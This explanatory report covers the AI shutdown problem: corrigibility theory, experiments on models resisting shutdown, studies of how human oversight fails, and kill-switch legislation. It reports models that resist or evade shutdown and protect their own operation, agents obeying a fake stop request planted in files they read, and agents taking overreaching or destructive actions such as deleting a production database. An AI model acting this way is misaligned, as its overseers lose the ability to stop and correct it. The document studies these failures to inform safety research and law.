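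Sometimes a machine should not defer. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, where the car should not give the child an off switch. In their model, the person errs mostly when little is at stake, so the errors do less harm than they would at a fixed error rate ε. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) solves the game for any belief the machine might have and any pattern of human error, and finds that the machine's choice depends on just five statistics.

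Designers can't solve the problem by making the machine as unsure as possible, because it would then choose badly what to propose. The game also covers a single decision in which the person's response is the only source of information about *U*. If the machine could learn about *U* elsewhere, it might do better to disable the switch, find out, and then decide. Above all, the result depends on the machine trying to serve the person. If it pursues some other goal, the person's decision to switch it off is no evidence of whether it is achieving that goal.

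### Learning the wrong lesson from a stop

A machine can learn from experience to avoid interruptions without reasoning about them. Suppose a delivery robot earns 10 points for a route past a school and 6 for a longer one. Staff turn it back from the school route half the time, which lowers that route's average to 5 points. The robot may learn to take the longer route, although staff only wanted to stop it on busy days.

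*Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) defines an agent as safely interruptible if, roughly, interruptions during training do not change the behaviour it eventually learns. This can depend on the agent's learning rule. For example, a robot might sometimes be forced to return before finishing a school route. Q-learning, a common method, values each step as if the agent will make the best available choice afterwards, so the forced returns do not lower the route's estimated value as long as the robot sometimes finishes it. A related method called Sarsa uses whatever the agent did next, including a forced return, so interruptions can lower the estimate. Orseau and Armstrong proved that Q-learning is already safely interruptible and that a simple change makes Sarsa so too.

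Newspapers called this work Google's "big red button" because Orseau worked at Google DeepMind. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) calls that description misleading, since a kill switch is easy to install and the hard part is training an agent that does not learn to avoid it. The problem is harder when several agents learn together. The 2016 proof concerns what an agent learns from being interrupted, so it is less reassuring about a system that has read about off switches and can work out in advance what a shutdown would do to its task.

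### What a corrigible system would do

Tolerating a stop is only part of what people might want. In 2015, Nate Soares and three colleagues used the word "corrigible" for a system that accepts correction. Thorstad lists their four requirements:

- It tolerates or helps its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off.
- It does not try to manipulate or deceive them.
- It tends to repair safety measures, such as a shutdown button, if they break.
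- It preserves their ability to correct it or shut it down as it changes.

One approach researchers have examined is to adjust a system's goals so that it scores equally well whether or not somebody presses its off switch. According to Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, this at best produced a machine that was indifferent between disabling the switch and switching itself off. Such a machine has no reason to resist being switched off, but it also has no reason to repair a broken switch.

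In *The shutdown problem*, the philosopher Elliott Thornley (2024) tries to show exactly why it is hard to design an agent that shuts down when someone presses a button, doesn't try to prevent or cause the press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. He proves three theorems, each resting on conditions that look harmless.

According to the first theorem, an agent that prefers the button to stay unpressed will try to prevent the press, and an agent that prefers a press will try to cause one. This holds if, among other conditions, the agent has consistent preferences, thinks at least one step ahead, and doesn't care about tampering with the button for its own sake.

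The second theorem shows that a useful agent will usually have a preference one way or the other. For example, an agent might discover between zero and five facts in either a short run or a long one, and always prefer more facts when the runs are equally long. There are 36 ways to pair a short run with a long one. If the agent can rank every pair of options or call them exactly equal, it can be neutral about at most six of these pairs. It prefers one run in each of the other 30 or more, so it has a reason to influence the button.

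The third theorem shows that patient agents will make sacrifices to influence the button. Suppose an agent would rather find 3 facts today and 9 tomorrow than 5 each day, and would rather find 5 each day than find 5 today and be off tomorrow. It must then prefer 3 today and 9 tomorrow to 5 today followed by a shutdown, so it will give up 2 facts today to stay on. The more patient an agent is, the more it will give up, and patience is part of what makes an agent useful.

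Thorstad thinks the first theorem leaves out how a request to shut down can change an agent's preferences. His dog would like to eat something disgusting off the pavement but drops it when told to, because being told changes what the dog prefers. A request to shut down is likewise evidence that carrying on would be harmful, and an agent that cares about people's wishes would not be indifferent to tampering with the button after such a request. Thornley doubts that engineers could train an aversion to tampering that was strong and general enough to rely on, partly because tampering is a complicated concept. Thorstad replies that this matters only if the agent is already inclined to ignore people. The theorems are most useful as a list of properties, at least one of which a safe agent must lack, but they do not show that real systems have all of them.

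### Training a system not to care how long it runs

Thornley's own remedy is to drop the condition that an agent can rank every pair of options. *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley, 2025) proposes training agents to have preferences only between courses of action that end in shutdown after the same number of steps. The agent would prefer producing five facts to producing four in runs of equal length, but would have no preference between runs of different lengths, however many facts each produced. Thornley uses "no preference" to mean that the agent chooses at random.

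To train this, engineers give the agent less reward for repeatedly picking runs of the same length and hide from it which lengths it picked before. The agent then does best by choosing lengths at random. Thornley argues that such an agent would not give up anything to change when it is shut down, even if its other goals were bad. He offers this as a third line of defence, in case engineers fail to make an agent do what people want or to make it reliably averse to resisting shutdown.

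Incomplete preferences can leave an agent open to bad trades. Someone who prefers mint ice cream with chocolate chips to plain mint, but has no preference between either of them and pistachio, might swap mint with chocolate chips for pistachio and then pistachio for plain mint. An agent that noticed this risk might fill in its missing preferences, including those about shutdown. Thornley answers that the agent could instead make a plan and stick to it. Some philosophers think that is irrational, but engineers only need to be able to train an agent to do it.

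A more practical objection is that the method can reduce performance. Carissa Cullen, Thornley and colleagues tested it in 2026 on simple agents that collect coins in small grids. Thorstad describes a grid in which pressing a button extends the game from two steps to five and makes more coins available. An ordinary agent learns to press the button. The neutral agent still chooses at random between the short and the long game, however many coins the long one offers. Thorstad calls the resulting loss of coins a safety tax. Whether this loss is worth accepting depends on how likely systems are to resist shutdown without the method.

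Conitzer proposes making shutdown the system's main goal, an idea also found in earlier work by Simon Goldstein and Pamela Robinson, among others. The system runs inside two nested enclosures with an off switch between them. Engineers deliberately make the inner enclosure weak enough that any dangerous ability would also let the system reach the switch. A system too weak to reach it does useful work as a secondary goal, while one that is stronger than expected turns itself off without anyone first having to notice the danger.

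The valve works only if engineers anticipate every dangerous ability and ensure that each one would let the system reach the switch quickly. Conitzer also worries that the system might finish its other work before shutting down, or choose a destructive way of getting itself shut down. Even if the valve works, the system's owners might restart it with a stronger inner enclosure because they want the work done, and repeat this until the valve no longer protects anyone.

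### Do current models stop when told to?

Early tests suggested serious resistance. Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen models a series of maths problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would trigger a shutdown. Thorstad reports that OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted in 88% to 95% of runs. Instructing the models to allow the shutdown cut the rate to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Telling Grok 4 that shutdown took priority over every other instruction reduced its rate to 2%.

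Researchers at Google DeepMind then also told three leading models how to comply, and the resistance disappeared. It also disappeared when they told the models that they were being shut down to be wiped and replaced with a more capable system. A drive to survive should have made the models resist more after learning this, so unclear instructions explain these results better.

Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026), in *ShutdownMod*, ran a much larger test of newer models. They took records of agents doing software work, inserted a request to stop partway through, and let the agent check a digital signature to confirm the request was genuine. They ran 63,000 tests, combining seven models, 150 tasks or recorded sessions, six wordings of the request and ten points of interruption. The models failed to comply in about 2% of tests overall, with rates of 0.8% on one set of tasks, 3.6% on another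 and 1.4% in replayed sessions with real developers.

The set with the highest rate was Terminal-Bench 2, in which agents work through a command line. Biyani and colleagues also ran a smaller version in which agents could not check who had sent the request, and another in which a fake request to stop appeared in files or data the agent was reading:

| Model | Did not stop, signature available | Did not stop, no signature | Obeyed a fake request |
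|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

Without signed stop requests, a model that readily stops for its operator also tends to stop for an impostor. Fable 5 ignored nearly a quarter of the stop requests it could not verify, but none of those it could. A way to prove who is asking made the stop far more reliable for most of these models.

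Signing the request to stop did not always make agents comply. In the replayed developer sessions, 61% of the failures came after the agent had confirmed that the request was genuine. In roughly a quarter to a third of the failures on each set of tasks, agents said that the task came first or was nearly done. Some treated a warning that their budget was running out as a reason to hurry, although the same message told them to stop. On Terminal-Bench 2, the reason agents gave most often was that the request looked suspicious.

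Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *SurvAIval*, found much higher rates with a harder test. In their 142 scenarios, an agent learns that the right decision would shut down, replace, restrict or retrain it, and the person it works for leaves the decision to the agent. Agents acted to protect their own operation in 26.4% of 6,944 episodes across 15 models. In 70% of the episodes where they did so, the right outcome never happened. Rates of self-protection ranged from 4% for Gemini 4 Argon to 64% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

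In Biyani and colleagues' main tests, Gemini 3.1 Pro failed to stop at most 1.1% of the time on any set of tasks, so its 64% in Zhang and colleagues' tests is not a fixed trait of the model. Biyani and colleagues gave a direct order, whereas Zhang and colleagues let the agent judge its own case and also counted milder behaviour. Claude Haiku 5.5 scored 61%, but in 43% of its cases it handed the decision back to the person, which can be reasonable. The practical lesson for anyone running agents is to give a clear order that the agent can verify, rather than leave the decision to the agent.

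The cause of the behaviour is harder to establish. Agents cited their own fate in 37% of the self-protective episodes, the task in 30% and other people in 19%. Some comparisons suggest self-protection. The agent blocked the right outcome in 24% of episodes when it faced permanent deletion, but in 12% when it faced restriction. Other comparisons suggest other causes, as when a coding agent told to remove itself and its memory resisted in 10% of episodes, but in 54% when that memory held the only copy of a free clinic's notes.

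*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) reviewed two earlier studies of self-preservation and rated both as weak evidence. The models may have been playing a role suggested by the scenario, or following instructions as they understood them. The newer comparisons make role-play a less complete explanation but do not rule it out. A system playing a role can still do damage if it has real tools.

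Models might also behave better because they recognise that they are being tested. Zhang and colleagues found that telling agents they were in an evaluation lowered the rate only from 68% to 60%. Biyani and colleagues had other models judge how much each transcript looked like an evaluation. The replayed developer sessions scored about the same as records of real use, while the standard tasks were much easier to recognise as evaluations. The low failure rate in the replayed sessions is therefore hard to attribute to models recognising a test.

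Biyani and colleagues tested only how systems respond once they receive a request to stop. A system that persuaded its operator never to send one would have scored as fully compliant. The goals in their tests also came from the task, so the results are little evidence of how a system that picked up a harmful goal in training would behave. They recorded an agent's answer to the request, but not whether its program stayed off afterwards. External stops, such as cancelling credentials, are therefore still necessary even for a model that has always agreed to stop.

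## How often is a harmful system stopped, and why do people fail to stop it?

External stops work only if somebody uses them. Perez studied the AI Incident Database to find out how often that happens. The database is a non-profit organisation's public catalogue of alleged harms and near harms that would not have happened without an AI system. His copy, from May 2026, held 1,480 incidents going back to 2003. He used 80 of them to develop his questions and studied the other 1,400.

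Two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, did the first round of coding without access to each other's answers. For each incident, they coded whether AI was central to the harm, what stopped the system, and whether anything else could have stopped it. Perez fixed these questions before the coding began. He also registered his rules for settling disagreements before applying them to the full set, but after looking at the disagreements in a preview of 200 incidents.

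AI turned out to be incidental in 187 cases, which left 1,213. In 972 of those, or 80%, nothing stopped the system. The other 241 stops came from these sources:

| What stopped the system | Incidents | Share of stops |
|---|---|---|
| A private decision, such as a developer withdrawing its product | 76 | 32% |
| An order from a government agency | 58 | 24% |
| A court order | 41 | 17% |
| A platform or cloud company cutting the system off | 34 | 14% |
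| A technical cut-off inside the system | 32 | 13% |

Kill switches in the narrow sense (the last row of the table) were therefore the rarest kind of stop. A more typical stop came in 2016, when Microsoft took its chatbot Tay offline within a day, after it began posting racist messages. In 2019 the US aviation regulator grounded every Boeing 737 MAX after flight-control software contributed to two fatal crashes.

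Perez does not count an apology, a later patch or a lawsuit as a stop, nor does he count a withdrawal after the harm is complete. That rule about withdrawals is hard to apply consistently. He counts Uber's suspension of testing after Elaine Herzberg's death as a stop, but not a Californian shopping mall's decision to dock its security robots within days of one hitting a small child, although both decisions came after the injury and took the machines out of use. Perez reports that deciding the contested cases the other way would raise the share of cases without a stop to about 86%.

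### What was missing

In 340 of the 972 cases without a stop, somebody had a way to stop the system and did not use it. In the other 632, a way to stop it was possible, but nobody had put one in place. Neither the models nor Perez found a case in which stopping was impossible even in principle.

Perez then sorted those 632 cases by what was missing. In 506, a means of stopping the system existed, but the legal or institutional authority to use it did not. American courts, for example, went on using COMPAS, a program that scores defendants' risk of reoffending, for years after critics had documented its errors and racial skew. Switching it off would have been easy, but no institution was responsible for reviewing and withdrawing it. In the other 126 cases, the technology was missing. In 2016, for example, a Tesla on Autopilot drove under a white lorry because its cameras did not distinguish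 the trailer from a bright sky.

The balance changes with the kind of harm and the kind of system. The table divides the same 632 cases in both ways:

| | Authority missing | Technology missing | Share lacking authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Kind of harm** | | | |
| Economic | 128 | 11 | 92% |
| Societal | 129 | 14 | 90% |
| Informational | 236 | 50 | 83% |
| Physical | 13 | 51 | 20% |
| **Kind of system** | | | |
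| Tool that does not act on its own | 467 | 71 | 87% |
| System that assists a human decision | 34 | 25 | 58% |
| System that acts over several steps with little supervision | 5 | 30 | 14% |

The bottom row provides little evidence about AI agents of the kind that broke into Hugging Face. Of its 30 technical gaps, 15 involve vehicles, eight robots and only six software agents. The top rows depend on how Perez codes deepfakes and similar content. He counts them as cases where legal authority is lacking, because no duty or remedy works across borders. He also told the models that reliable screening of such content is not technically feasible, so another researcher could move many of these cases into the technology column.

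The share of systems that were stopped rose with autonomy, from 18% of tools to 23% of assisting systems and 32% of autonomous systems. With the kind of harm held constant, the odds of a stop were about three times as high for autonomous systems as for tools. Perez cannot tell whether institutions are warier of autonomous machines or the machines are more dangerous. Permits may also explain some of the difference, since an agency can suspend a robotaxi's permit but publishing a deepfake doesn't require one.

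Only two incidents in the data involved a system resisting a stop. In 2022 a Cruise robotaxi pulled away from a police officer who had stopped it, and in 2025 the chatbot Grok kept inserting a political theme into unrelated answers despite its operators' first attempts to correct it. Neither is clear evidence of a machine trying to protect itself. The data do not include the Hugging Face attack, which happened later.

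### How far to trust the figures

The catalogue lists reported failures, and successful stops, such as a robot braking in time, are seldom reported. The 80% figure is therefore not the probability that a malfunctioning system will go unstopped. Half the incidents date from 2024 or later, and visible harms such as deepfakes are more likely to be reported than less noticeable ones.

The models agreed 91% of the time on whether AI was central, 80% on what stopped the system and 60% on what could have stopped it. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.47, 0.46 and 0.32 respectively. Kappa tends to look low when most answers fall into one category, as they do here, but 0.32 is still weak. Perez also rechecked 24 of the harder cases on which the models had agreed, and changed five. He has no agreement figure for the division between missing authority and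 missing technology. The evidence that most harmful systems in the catalogue kept running is much stronger than the evidence for why they did.

Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, examined what the person involved could do in 695 incidents. The incidents came from the same database and one other, so the study is not a fully independent check. In 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot repeatedly declared its love to a journalist, who could close the window. In 2025, Replit's coding agent deleted a company founder's production database, and he found out only afterwards. Wang and colleagues conclude that a person's chance to intervene depends on how much the agent completes between human checks. Whoever deploys the agent sets that interval, so a model that is easy to stop at one company can be impossible to stop in time at another.

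### Twenty minutes beside a stop button

Shortly before five in the morning on 27 February 2026, Steven McCluskey, 40, fell at the bottom of an escalator at Davis station in Somerville, near Boston. The steps caught his clothes, and his shirt tightened around his throat. About a dozen people walked past before anyone called for help, according to Elevator World's *Fatal MBTA Escalator Accident Back in the News Amid Probe*. The emergency call came roughly 18 minutes after the fall by its account, and about 20 by Perez's. A transit employee stopped the escalator at 5:21, and McCluskey died ten days later.

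The passers-by had a marked stop button beside them and the authority to press it. Indifference does not fully explain what happened either, because two people briefly tried to pull McCluskey free before moving on, though they left the machine running. Others may not have recognised an emergency, or may have assumed that staff were coming, but nobody has established which.

People do sometimes press the stop button. In June, passers-by stopped another escalator in the Boston area when it trapped someone's clothing, and rescuers freed the person unhurt, according to the City of Cambridge's *Escalator Safety* (2026). On 31 July, the escalator at Davis station caught a second rider. The person in front of her pressed the stop button, and she escaped with a hand injury, according to WHDH's *New video shows escalator injury at Davis Square T station* (2026). Perez says the escalator stopped within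 about two minutes.

After McCluskey's death, the transit authority had begun reminding riders to use the buttons. The reminders may have helped, but so may the news coverage of his death. In July, another rider was also only a few steps away.

### Watching a machine that usually works

Pressing an escalator's stop button takes a second once somebody has decided to do it. A driver taking over from an automated car has to look up, work out what is happening, choose a response and carry it out. Drivers can get their hands back on the wheel before they understand the traffic around them, so a test that measures only when they touch the wheel will overestimate how ready they are.

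Staying ready is difficult when nothing happens. In the 1940s the psychologist Norman Mackworth had people watch a pointer move round a dial and report its rare double jumps. They missed more jumps as the session went on. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge later described how automating routine work turns people into supervisors and takes away the practice they need to step in well.

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) tested how well people supervise an AI agent that writes code. Each of 36 participants completed six short programming tasks. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, faulty and visibly failed an automatic check in two, and faulty but passed the check in the other two. Participants knew that the check covered only basic functions.

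Participants found and fixed the hidden fault in 28 of 71 tasks, or 39%. In 34 of the 43 tasks where they missed it, they rated their confidence in their work at four or five out of five. Time spent was a better indicator of success than confidence. They averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the fault and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it.

A visible failure made people more careful, but perhaps not for long. Participants caught 12 of 24 hidden faults that came immediately after a visible one, but only 1 of 11 when a single correct task came in between. Only six people faced those 11 faults, so the size of the drop is very uncertain.

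### Approving what an agent proposes

Many companies try to keep people in control by having an agent describe its steps. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies, each with 12 people, on an agent that operates a web browser. In the first, the participants worked at a large technology company and already knew such agents, but ten of twelve attempts to compare the cost of aquarium tickets and annual passes ended in a wrong answer. One person ordering a pizza read in the log that the agent had put three items in the basket and believed it, although the basket held two.

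The team then designed a display that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster with it, by 0.65 standard deviations, but their accuracy barely changed (0.18). When they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right, by 0.85 standard deviations. These estimates are rough because the study had 12 people, but a display is a poor safeguard if it makes reviewers more confident when they are wrong.

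Approval can also fail when people see exactly what an agent wants to do. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people without software backgrounds supervise an agent through a simulated day. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond what they had asked for. One group approved or refused each action. A second model reviewed the actions for another group. The third group set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data.

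The standing rules blocked the least overreach, 20 percentage points less than case-by-case approval (95% confidence interval 8 to 32) and 14.5 points less than the reviewing model (3 to 26). Participants had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so most decisions still came back to them. They personally approved 133 of the 148 overreaching actions that went ahead in this group.

At four rules per person, 140 rules implies 35 participants, who faced 245 overreaching actions in total. About 60% of these actions got through. Case-by-case approval did 20 points better, but roughly 40% still got through. Some participants may not have minded, since the money and messages were not real. But reviewers who consider only whether an action seems reasonable will approve many actions they would refuse if they checked whether they had requested them.

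### Training, authority and automatic triggers

Reed and colleagues expect firms to use training and internal procedures to keep their staff from rubber-stamping what an AI system suggests. The coding experiment gives some evidence that feedback helps. After three tasks, Dissanayake and colleagues showed participants how their solutions had really performed, and participants then fixed 51% of the hidden faults, up from 28%. Every participant got this feedback, so practice may explain part of the gain. Advanced programmers fixed 57% of the hidden faults and beginners fixed 17%, but there were only seven advanced programmers and six beginners. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference.

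Clear authority to stop a system is necessary but can achieve little by itself. Pilots must break off a landing if the approach is unstable, and they have the training and authority to do so. Perez cites a 2017 Flight Safety Foundation project which found that they break off only about 3% of unstable approaches. Most of the others end in a normal landing, which rewards the pilot for continuing. The aviation industry has responded with automated warnings that pilots find hard to ignore.

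Automatic triggers avoid some of this hesitation. *Wink* (2026) describes a system that checks a coding agent every five steps and steers it back if it seems to be misbehaving. In a test on live traffic, the system flagged misbehaviour in 18.6% of 3,864 checks when it only watched and in 15.1% of 4,168 checks when it corrected the agent, a reduction of nearly a fifth. But the same detector triggered the corrections and measured the result, so both figures omit any misbehaviour it cannot recognise.

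A trigger also needs a definition of when to stop the system. In *The Saturation Trap and the Subjectivity of Intervention Timing* (2026), three people marked where somebody should have interrupted a coding agent during a run of 56 actions. Each marked between six and 15 actions, and they hardly agreed on which. One run is weak evidence, but it suggests why a numerical limit, such as the $2 million limit that Knight Capital never connected to its orders, is easier to automate than a judgement that an agent has gone wrong.

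### What false alarms cost

Every unnecessary alert uses up some of a reviewer's attention. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) compares a safeguard that refers five actions a day to a person with one that refers 500, which would take more than eight hours to review at a minute each. It argues that a tired reviewer will approve the one dangerous request among hundreds of harmless ones, so referring more actions can make a system less safe.

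Yan's results don't show this effect. People who answered 18 prompts blocked more overreach than people who answered about 11, but the two groups' tasks differed in other ways, and 18 prompts may be too few to tire anyone. In ordinary use, people seem to change how they supervise as they gain experience. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites measurements by Anthropic in which experienced users let agents act without approval more often but also interrupted them more often, though not necessarily at better times.

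False alarms also waste time and money. Perez cites the British train company Greater Anglia, which counted 219 malicious uses of its passenger alarms in 2018. They caused more than 4,100 minutes of delay, or about 19 minutes each.

Fear of false alarms can lead an organisation to keep quiet about a stop control. Washington's transit authority once avoided publicising the stop buttons on its escalators because it worried pranksters would press them and make riders fall. It ordered prominent signs only after a rider was strangled when their clothing caught in an escalator.

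## What stops do laws require, and who may order one?

When a harmful system had no working stop, Perez usually found that legal or institutional authority was missing rather than technology. Laws on AI have done little to supply that authority. Perez surveyed forty AI governance instruments across the United States, Europe, China, South Korea and Vietnam and found only seven with binding requirements about stopping a system. None fully sets out how several parties should coordinate a stop, what they must preserve, or when the system may run again.

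A law can require a company to keep a working way to stop its system, and it can let someone outside the company order a stop. An 1893 American law did only the first, requiring interstate railways to fit brakes that let the engineer control the whole train's speed. An order is of little use if the company can't carry it out quickly, and a company with an off switch may be unwilling to use it without an order.

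### Europe's stop button and Korea's emergency shutdown

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to build high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, so that people can oversee and halt them, for example with a "stop" button. These measures need only be appropriate and proportionate, which leaves providers some room. The article sets no time limit for halting and doesn't define what evidence justifies stopping the system. The people the deployer assigns to oversee the system can press the button, but a rejected applicant can't.

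Suppose an employer notices that its software puts almost everyone over 50 at the bottom of its rankings. The person overseeing the software can halt it. The employer must suspend use once it has reason to think that the software endangers health, safety or fundamental rights even when staff follow its instructions.

If the national regulator investigates and finds a breach, it can order the company to correct, withdraw or recall the software. It sets the deadline, which can be no longer than 15 working days. If the company does too little, the regulator can ban or restrict the software in its own country, or have it withdrawn or recalled. A withdrawal only keeps the software from reaching new customers, so an employer that already has it could keep using it. A recall takes it out of service or disables it for existing customers too.

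The European Commission has similar powers over general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots. It can tell a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. If the provider refuses, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

These powers suit faults that last for months. Fifteen working days is three weeks, but OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face and finished their attack in about three days. The Act also exempts most research and testing before a system reaches the market, so it probably would not have covered the unreleased model in that attack. And because the EU has postponed the high-risk duties, the Act does not yet require anyone to build the stop button.

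Under South Korea's Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization, which Perez also discusses, a central government agency may request an "emergency shutdown" to prevent urgent danger to people's lives or bodies. The company must comply unless it has a good reason not to. The Act goes further than Article 14 because it specifies an authority outside the company and the danger that justifies a stop. But it would not cover an AI agent that was emptying bank accounts, and a company might be able to find out what counts as a good reason only by refusing a request.

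### California drops the kill switch, then revives it

In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which applied to models that cost more than $100 million and took more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations to train. It also covered some models adapted from these for more than $10 million, according to the text in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)*. Before training such a model, the developer had to be able to carry out a "full shutdown" promptly, which meant halting the training, the model and every version of it that the developer controlled.

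SB 1047 would also have required the developer to write down in advance when it would use the shutdown, and to consider whether using it could disrupt critical infrastructure. Companies that rented out large computing clusters would have needed a way to cut off the machines a customer was using to train or run models. But the bill gave no state official the power to order a shutdown directly. The attorney general would have had to ask a court to order one.

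OpenAI, Meta, Google and Hugging Face all criticised the bill (Jackson, 2025, *California Needs AI Law to Protect from 'Irreversible Harms'*), and one complaint was that its requirements were technically infeasible. That objection is strongest for open models, since no developer can shut down copies on other people's computers, but the final bill limited the shutdown duty to models that the developer controlled. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, arguing that it singled out models by size and cost when smaller ones could be just as dangerous, and that it might give the public a false sense of security.

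The expert report that Newsom commissioned after the veto did not mention a kill switch, according to Jackson. The law that followed in September 2025, SB 53, doesn't require one either. A California State Assembly analysis called the law "much narrower than its predecessor". According to AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), it requires large developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks, issue transparency reports and report critical safety incidents. They normally have 15 days to report an incident.

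*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) describes a dilemma in which regulating early may lock in bad policy and waiting may leave people exposed. SB 53 therefore started with disclosure, which was meant to produce evidence for later laws, and New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks. But a state may learn from a company's report that a model is dangerous and still have no quick way to stop it.

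The Hugging Face attack changed Newsom's position. On 18 September 2026, he ordered state agencies to develop new safety rules and revived the kill switch idea from the bill he had vetoed, according to Kuang (2026), in *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*. In the order, he also asked a group of experts how companies and the state could shut down dangerous models before they did more harm.

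The state's Government Operations Agency published the resulting recommendations on 18 November. Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) lists the main ones:

- Companies would need verified containment protocols for shutting down their own models.
- The state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency.
- Independent organisations would test models throughout training, development and deployment.
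- The state could cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input.

SB 1047 would have required a yearly independent audit of whether developers met its safety duties, including the shutdown duty. The new proposals go further and would let the state cap recursive self-improvement and order a shutdown without first going to court. The governor's announcement does not specify which official would give the order, what evidence they would need or how a company could challenge it.

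The recommendations are not law, so the legislature would have to settle those points. On 7 December, lawmakers introduced a package of bills that includes emergency shutdown plans and a temporary moratorium on self-improving AI, according to KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026). One proposal, the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, combines transparency duties with limits on computing resources, White (2026) reports in *California state lawmakers introduce 2027 AI safety bills*. Newsom leaves office in January 2027, so his successor will decide whether to sign any of the bills.

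Congress could also override the state. Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026) describes a draft federal law, the Great American AI Act, that would block state rules on AI model development for three years. Nobody has formally introduced it.

### Two federal bills

The federal government has no general power to halt an AI system. A June 2026 executive order recognises the risks of advanced models and AI agents, but Perez points out that it does not establish who may halt them. When the government wanted to restrict two Anthropic models that month, it used export controls.

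On 23 July, two days after OpenAI admitted its part in the Hugging Face attack, members of the House of Representatives introduced two bipartisan bills to fill this gap. Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, sponsor the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026). It would apply to companies that offer AI to others and earned at least $500 million the previous year from systems that each took more than $100 million of computing power to develop. These companies would have to be able to stop a model from running, cut off all its users, suspend particular accounts and shut the system down.

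The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), from Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, mostly concerns safety plans, audits and incident reports for developers of models that took more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train. Section 8 provides for emergency orders, but the bill does not expressly require developers to maintain a means of shutting a model down.

| | AI Kill Switch Act | FRONTIER Act |
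|---|---|---|
| Who gives the order | The Secretary of Homeland Security, through the federal cybersecurity agency, after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence | The Secretary of Commerce, after consulting a new under secretary for AI security |
| Trigger | A "covered incident" has occurred | A model presents an imminent catastrophic risk |
| Use by customers | Covered | Covered |
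| The developer's internal use | Probably covered if the company also sells qualifying AI | Covered |
| Training | No express power | Covered |
| Duration | No limit | Up to 45 days for a provisional order, then 90 days for a final order, which the Secretary can renew |
| Review | A petition to the Secretary within 48 hours, and an appeals court within 60 days | A hearing at the Commerce Department, and a court after a final order |
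| Maximum penalty for disobeying | $20 million a day | $10 million a day, and up to ten years in prison for wilful violations |
| Proof of compliance | The company confirms, and the government must check | No check required |

An advantage of the AI Kill Switch Act is that officials would have to verify a company's shutdown report by audit, inspection or similar means. OpenAI missed one saved version of its research models when it locked the others in July, so a company can honestly report a complete shutdown and be wrong. The FRONTIER Act lets the attorney general ask a court to enforce an order, but somebody would first have to discover that the company had disobeyed it.

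If fined $20 million a day, a company with the minimum $500 million in qualifying annual revenue would owe that whole amount after 25 days. A much richer company might treat the fine as a business expense. The FRONTIER Act's prison term puts some of the responsibility on individuals, including a manager who tells staff to ignore an order.

Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary of Commerce could issue an order that bars only one group of users, forbids only one kind of use, or applies only while a certain safeguard is missing. Unless the order provides otherwise, it would also cover modified versions of the model and later models trained largely on its outputs, so a developer could not avoid the order by slightly retraining and renaming the model.

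LegiScan's *US HB9925* lists the FRONTIER Act as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee. Neither bill has become law. Both will lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, unless it passes them first. Their sponsors could reintroduce them.

The bills would also conflict if Congress passed both as written. Under the FRONTIER Act, emergency orders would be the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict an advanced model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. Another law could provide a different way only by expressly referring to Section 8. The AI Kill Switch Act does not do so, but adding that reference would remove the conflict. Without it, the Secretary of Homeland Security might still argue that an order under the AI Kill Switch Act was allowed because it responded to a past incident rather than an imminent risk.

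### How much danger justifies an order

Four kinds of event count as a covered incident under the AI Kill Switch Act:

- Someone or something interferes with a lawful instruction to shut the system down.
- The system does something unintended that kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage.
- The system conceals an ability, intention or action from a monitor or shutdown mechanism.
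- The system pursues a goal that neither its developer nor its operator intended.

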